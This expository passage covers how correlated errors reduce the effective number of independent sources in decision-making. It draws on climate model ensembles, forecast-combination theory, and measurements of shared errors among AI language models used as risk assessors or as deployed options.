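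A planner can make the same mistake with a long list of risk models. If they all assume that treatments A and B respond to the virus in the same way, or all assume that the two have nothing in common, the list leaves out uncertainty about how the treatments are related, however much the models differ on each one. Epstein and Halevy give the example of an investor who explains stock returns by a few known common causes and suspects that others are missing. The investor cannot name the missing causes, but any of them could make stocks that look unrelated fall together.

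## When the risk models share errors: how many independent opinions are there?

Ten research groups that all recommend treatment B may give a health agency little more information than one group would, if they all relied on the same data. This correlation between sources of information is separate from correlation between options, since two treatments can fail for unrelated reasons while everyone assessing them makes the same mistake.

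### The effective number of sources

Suppose N groups each estimate how much better B is than A. Each estimate has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two groups have a correlation of ρ. To find the variance of the average estimate, add up N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρs², then divide by N²:

variance of the average = s²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N.

If the errors were independent, averaging n groups would give a variance of s²/n. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives

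effective number of sources = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

This is the number of independent groups whose average would be as accurate as the average of the N correlated ones.

| Error correlation | 2 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The ceiling exists because averaging reduces only the errors that differ between groups. If the groups' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging a hundred groups reduces error barely more than averaging ten.

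The correlation in the formula is between the groups' errors, not their answers. Two excellent groups will usually agree because both are right, so their agreement is no reason to discount either.

### What near-copies do to the shares

In the two-model example, M1 and M2 each have a weight of one half. Suppose one research group supports M1 and another supports M2. A third group then reruns the second group's code and also reports M2. A planner who gives every group the same weight now puts two thirds on M2, although nobody has learned anything new. The table shows how this changes B's share, and how the share changes if the third group reruns the first group's code and reports M1 instead.

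| Rule | No copies | M2 counted twice | M1 counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Smooth, θ = 0.1 | 0.56 | 1 | 0 |
| Smooth, θ = 1 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Maxmin | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Minimax regret | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

For a moderately cautious planner, one duplicate risk model is enough to end the split in either direction. A very cautious planner relies less on the weights assigned to the models, so the duplicate affects the decision less.

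A partly copied model should count as a fraction of an extra source. If the third group reused most of the second group's code, and the two groups' errors have a correlation of 0.8, together they count as 1.11 sources. Giving M2 1.11 votes and M1 one vote raises M2's weight to 53 per cent, and B's share at θ = 0.1 becomes 0.66. This is better than giving every group a full vote, but it is only a rule of thumb, because the formula describes the accuracy of an average, whereas μ is the probability that a risk model is correct.

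Duplicate risk models don't affect maxmin or minimax regret, because listing a model twice changes neither the lowest welfare nor the largest regret. But neither rule protects against a mistake that all the groups share. If every group relied on the same faulty trial, the list may omit the true risk model, and including twenty more groups that used the trial would not add it.

Copies don't change the result of the misspecification rule of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues either, but that rule also guards against distributions outside the list. A planner who discovers that twenty groups amount to two independent opinions has a good reason to lower the penalty on those distributions.

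### Climate models and "model democracy"

The groups that build climate models mostly decide for themselves whether to join the international comparisons that policymakers rely on. Manski notes that the climate scientist Reto Knutti has called this "model democracy". Nobody screens the entrants because there are no agreed criteria for doing so. Most methods then combine the results into a single projection, often by simple averaging.

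Climate models from different research groups have a lot in common. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* that the groups share literature, ideas for representing physical processes and the data they use for evaluation. They also share code. In *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multi-Model Ensemble*, Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell (2015) looked at an archive that then listed 61 climate models, and more than a quarter of the models they studied used some version of the same atmosphere component. One climate model took its atmosphere, ocean, sea ice and land code from another and added a treatment of ocean waves.

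Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated how many independent models would be equivalent to the 24 climate models that contributed to a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They compared each model's simulation of the late twentieth century with observations for 35 quantities, such as rainfall and surface temperature, and mapped the errors. They then removed the error pattern common to the whole group and measured how similar the remaining errors were. The 24 models were equivalent to about 9 independent ones by one method and about 7.5 by another. Another model would have added 1 to 1.5 per cent more information, compared with 4.2 per cent if all the models had been independent.

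When Pennell and Reichler left the common error in, the second method gave only three to four. This lower figure is more relevant to a planner, who needs to know how far the whole group might be from the truth. Even so, it is probably generous by the standard of the formula above. If every pair had the same correlation, the second method would amount to

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ²),

which uses ρ² where the formula uses ρ. With 24 climate models and a correlation of 0.5, it gives 3.6 and the formula gives 1.9.

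Suppose a ministry is dividing farmland between two crops, and M1 and M2 describe two possible regional climates, with the same welfare figures as before. Nine of 24 climate models predict M1 and 15 predict M2, so counting each model equally gives M2 a weight of 62.5 per cent. But ten of the 15 share an atmosphere component. Counting those ten as one model leaves nine for M1 and six for M2, which lowers M2's weight to 40 per cent. With θ = 0.1, crop B's share of the land then falls from 100 per cent to 19 per cent. The right answer is probably somewhere in between, because climate models that share an atmosphere component may still differ in other ways.

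Keeping one climate model per institution would not solve the problem because, as Sanderson and colleagues explain, some institutions build several quite different climate models, while others share code with each other. They propose giving less weight to climate models whose outputs closely resemble those of others. That risks penalising two climate models that are similar because both are accurate, so their scheme also considers how well each matches observations. Annan (2017) argues that any discussion of independence must start from a clear definition of the term.

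The average prediction has been more accurate than the typical climate model, which is often cited in defence of averaging, but Manski replies that this may be a matter of algebra. If one climate model overestimates warming by 1 degree and another by 3, their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. The average prediction is 2 degrees too high, so its squared error is only 4. It beats the typical climate model even though both err in the same direction, but it is still worse than the better one. Manski proposes choosing policy by minimax regret, which avoids weighting the climate models but still relies on them not all being wrong in the same way.

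### Combining forecasts when nobody knows the correlation

The effective number of sources is useful only if someone can estimate ρ. *Combining forecasts in the presence of ambiguity over correlation structures* (Levy and Razin, 2020) studies a decision maker who understands each forecast separately but not how the forecasts are related. The decision maker considers many possible relationships, each implying a different way to combine the forecasts.

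They start with the *naive* belief, which treats the forecasts as independent. Suppose M1 and M2 begin with equal weights, and each group has a 70 per cent chance of supporting the correct model. If the groups are independent, each group that supports M2 multiplies the odds on M2 by 7/3, and each group that supports M1 divides them by 7/3. Two groups for M2 and one for M1 therefore leave odds of 7 to 3 in favour of M2, or a weight of 70 per cent.

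Levy and Razin then set a limit, a, on how far the truth might depart from independence. The probability of this set of forecasts occurring together with a given state of the world must be between 1/a and a times what independence implies. With two risk models, the correct odds can differ from the naive odds by a factor of at most a². With a = 2, a planner who applies maxmin to the resulting range of weights gets the following shares.

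| Groups for M2 and M1 | Naive weight on M2 | Range of weights on M2 | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 70% | 37–90% | 0.73 |
| 10 and 5 | 98.6% | 94.5–99.6% | 1 |

Someone who averaged using the naive weight would put everything on B in both cases. With three groups, doubt about the correlation brings back the maxmin split, because the range includes weights at which A is better. With fifteen groups, everything stays on B despite that doubt, although the share of groups supporting M2 is two thirds in both cases.

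Levy and Razin find the same two effects in general. Doubt about correlation makes people cautious when the naive belief is vague, but when it is precise, they behave as though they had ignored correlation. This is worrying because many sources can make the naive belief precise even when it is wrong.

The result depends on *a* staying fixed as the number of sources grows. If ten groups are exact copies, the chance that they all support M2 when it is right is 0.7, while independence implies 0.028, so *a* would have to be at least 25. When M2 is wrong, *a* would have to be over 50,000. A planner who thinks the groups might be copies therefore can't keep the same modest limit however many groups report.

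Levy and Razin argue that analysts use modest limits in practice, because their methods have few parameters for correlation. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the rating agency Moody's rated securities built from large bundles of loans by simulating how individual loans would perform in 1,250 scenarios. Levy and Razin show that as the number of loans in a bundle grows, the rating comes to depend almost entirely on the naive belief. They also quote the forecaster Nate Silver, who calculated that Hillary Clinton would have had a 99.8 per cent chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election if polling errors in different states had been independent.

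### When one source is enough

A planner who knows nothing about how the sources are related might do best to use only one. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026) prove this for a decision maker who chooses between two actions, faces two possible states and prepares for the worst possible correlation.

In their example, a health agency is writing guidelines for a Covid treatment. Half the patients have Covid and half have flu. Treatment is worth 30 for a Covid patient and −20 for a flu patient. One study shows that 90 per cent of Covid patients and 50 per cent of flu patients have a cough. Another shows that 50 per cent of Covid patients and 90 per cent of flu patients have a fever. Nobody has studied the two symptoms together.

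Treating everyone with a cough yields ½(0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5 per patient, however the symptoms are related. Treating everyone without a fever yields 6.5. If the symptoms were independent within each disease, the best rule would use both and treat everyone except patients with a fever and no cough. That would yield 8.75. But suppose the symptoms are related in this way:

| | Cough and fever | Cough only | Fever only | Neither |
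|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Flu | 50% | 0% | 40% | 10% |

The table fits both studies, yet the combined rule now yields only 7.5. The agency does best by treating only the first two groups of patients, which means treating everyone with a cough. No rule can yield more than 8.5 if this table is correct, so none can guarantee more than that. By ignoring fever, the agency loses at most a quarter of a point if the symptoms are independent, and avoids the risk of losing a whole point.

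More actions can make a second source useful. De Oliveira and colleagues add a flu treatment for which fever is the better guide, and using fever to decide on it is again worth 8.5 per patient. Using cough to decide on one treatment and fever to decide on the other guarantees 17, while using a single symptom for both guarantees only 15. With two states, the agency never needs more sources than the number of actions minus one, however many are available.

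Their decision maker chooses a rule before seeing any signals and evaluates it under the correlation that is worst for the rule as a whole. Levy and Razin's decision maker has already seen the forecasts and considers the worst correlation given those forecasts. The first approach seems better suited to a published guideline, and the second to a single decision by a planner who already has the reports.

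A planner who relies on one source may still split the deployment. Suppose the planner listens only to the most reliable group, which thinks M1 and M2 are equally likely. That forecast leaves the planner unsure which risk model is right, so with θ = 0.1, B gets 56 per cent of the deployment. By contrast, the planner in the earlier example consulted all fifteen groups and put everything on B.

The theorem may not apply to a planner who wants to split. It covers a decision maker who averages payoffs over the two states and chooses between two actions or random mixtures of them. With a concave φ, a split can score higher than any such mixture, so the planner is choosing among many shares rather than two actions, and more than one source may be worth using.

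### Measurements on AI systems

Shared errors are unusually easy to study in AI systems such as language models, because researchers can ask many systems the same thousands of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two systems chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | AI systems | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
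|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even independent systems would agree more often than random guessing would produce. But that is a weaker explanation for why some pairs of systems agreed more than others. Two systems from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. More accurate systems also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when 20 systems rated 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

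Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion about accuracy in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). According to Kim and colleagues, the measure in that paper corrects for each system's accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probabilities that systems assign to each answer, not just their final choices.

Error correlations are higher for forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two systems' errors was 0.77. Spiro puts the effective number of forecasters at about 1.3 out of 3, although the formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2.

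The 0.77 probably overstates how far the systems share mistakes, because both errors in each pair include the same outcome. If two forecasters predicted tosses of a fair coin, and each said 50 per cent plus or minus an independent error of about 10 points, their errors measured against the outcomes would have a correlation of 0.96, even though their mistakes about the odds were unrelated. Still, Spiro found that all three systems overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which looks like a shared mistake.

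Extra copies of the same model add very little independent opinion. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, bet on the answers to 50 two-choice questions at a time. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. That figure stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 whether there were 5 copies or 40. The market of ten was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2 per cent of the time.

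Training a system to produce answers people prefer seems to be part of the cause. Begin and colleagues compared two versions of another system before and after this training. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. Between systems from four different families, the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten systems equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, so the correlations may be lower on other subjects.

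Replacing copies with different systems therefore helps, but it is less clear that buying them from different companies helps further. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI systems 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and measured how similar the remainder was for each of the 21 pairs of systems. Pairs of more capable systems behaved more alike, but having the same provider made no significant difference. With only 21 pairs, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Kim and colleagues found.

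Ross and colleagues also estimated that the variance of one system's remaining behaviour was 0.021, and that averaging any number of systems could not bring it below 0.010. That implies a correlation of about 0.48 between systems, so their average is worth at most about two independent sources. They explain that mixing families of systems removes quirks specific to one family, but not reactions to a situation that all systems share.

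Comparing how systems write may be a better way to choose a mixture. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected responses from 38 AI systems to 100 open-ended prompts. To measure shared structure, they tested how well a file-compression program could use one system's response to shorten another's, after allowing for length and the mix of characters. Systems whose responses had less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. The correlation between structural difference and shared errors averaged −0.22 after adjusting for capability and for how similar the responses were in meaning. Once they held structural similarity fixed, differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors.

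The practical gain was modest. Tieman and Markou used their measure to choose groups of five systems and had each group answer by majority vote. These groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups chosen without the measure.

### AI systems as risk assessors

Suppose a health agency asks ten AI systems how many more patients per hundred would recover on B than on A. The average answer is 2, and each system's error has a standard deviation of 4. The agency uses the version of minimax regret that squares regret before averaging.

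| Ten assessors | Error correlation | Effective number | Standard error of the average | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 10 | 1.3 | 98% |
| Different AI systems | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 86% |
| Copies of one AI system | 0.70 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 81% |

An agency that mistakes copies for independent assessors leaves 2 per cent of patients on A when it should leave 19 per cent. More copies would not help, because their standard error cannot fall below 3.3. The correlations come from quiz questions, and those for a medical judgement could be quite different.

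AI assessors may also repeat the errors of the human experts they are supposed to check, because they learned from the same literature. Across five subject areas, Spiro found a correlation of 0.87 between the AI systems' biases and those of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release. Five subject areas are too few to be conclusive, but it would be unwise to count an AI system as an independent opinion on a dispute between epidemiologists if it learned about the disease from their papers.

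If the options are also AI systems, an AI assessor may favour the ones that share its errors. Kim and colleagues had some AI systems grade others and checked the grades against the correct answers. The graders overrated systems less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. A hospital that used A's sister system to compare A with B might overestimate A under every risk model. No rule for handling disagreement would correct this, because the risk models would not disagree about it.

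### AI systems as options

The share formula from the discussion of options that fail together applies when A and B are themselves AI systems, such as two systems for reading medical scans. With σ = 4, θ = 0.1 and a lead of 0.5 for A, B gets 24 per cent of the scans if the correlation is 0.40 and none if it is 0.70. The formula uses the correlation between the two options' expected welfare across risk models. The studies of AI systems, including the one by Begin and colleagues, measure how often two systems make the same mistake on individual questions, so their figures can't be used in the formula.

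Each kind of correlation can be high when the other is low or absent. Suppose every risk model agrees that A and B each misread 10 per cent of scans, and that they misread the same ones. The systems' errors are perfectly correlated, but a split has no ambiguity to reduce because the models agree. If each scan goes to only one system, the expected number of misreadings is the same whether or not the errors overlap. The overlap would matter if both systems read every scan and the hospital wanted each to catch the other's mistakes.

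Suppose A and B have made unrelated mistakes on every test so far, but the risk models predict different error rates for a new type of scanner. One predicts that both systems will misread 5 per cent of scans, and the other predicts that both will misread 30 per cent. A split would then provide no protection against the higher error rate, and the low correlation between the systems' past mistakes would give a hospital false confidence in the hedge.

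Another experiment by Ross and colleagues comes closer to what the share formula requires. They tested three AI systems from two companies in a simulated market where the asset's true value changed over time. When the market commentary was neutral, every order the systems placed pushed the price towards the true value. When the commentary was misleading, with firm claims that the systems' value signal was 25 to 30 per cent too high, only 42 to 68 per cent of orders did. A planner who had one risk model with neutral commentary and another with misleading commentary would expect all three systems to do worse under the second. To estimate ρ for a real deployment, the planner would have to compare the options under many such conditions, including some that ordinary tests leave out.
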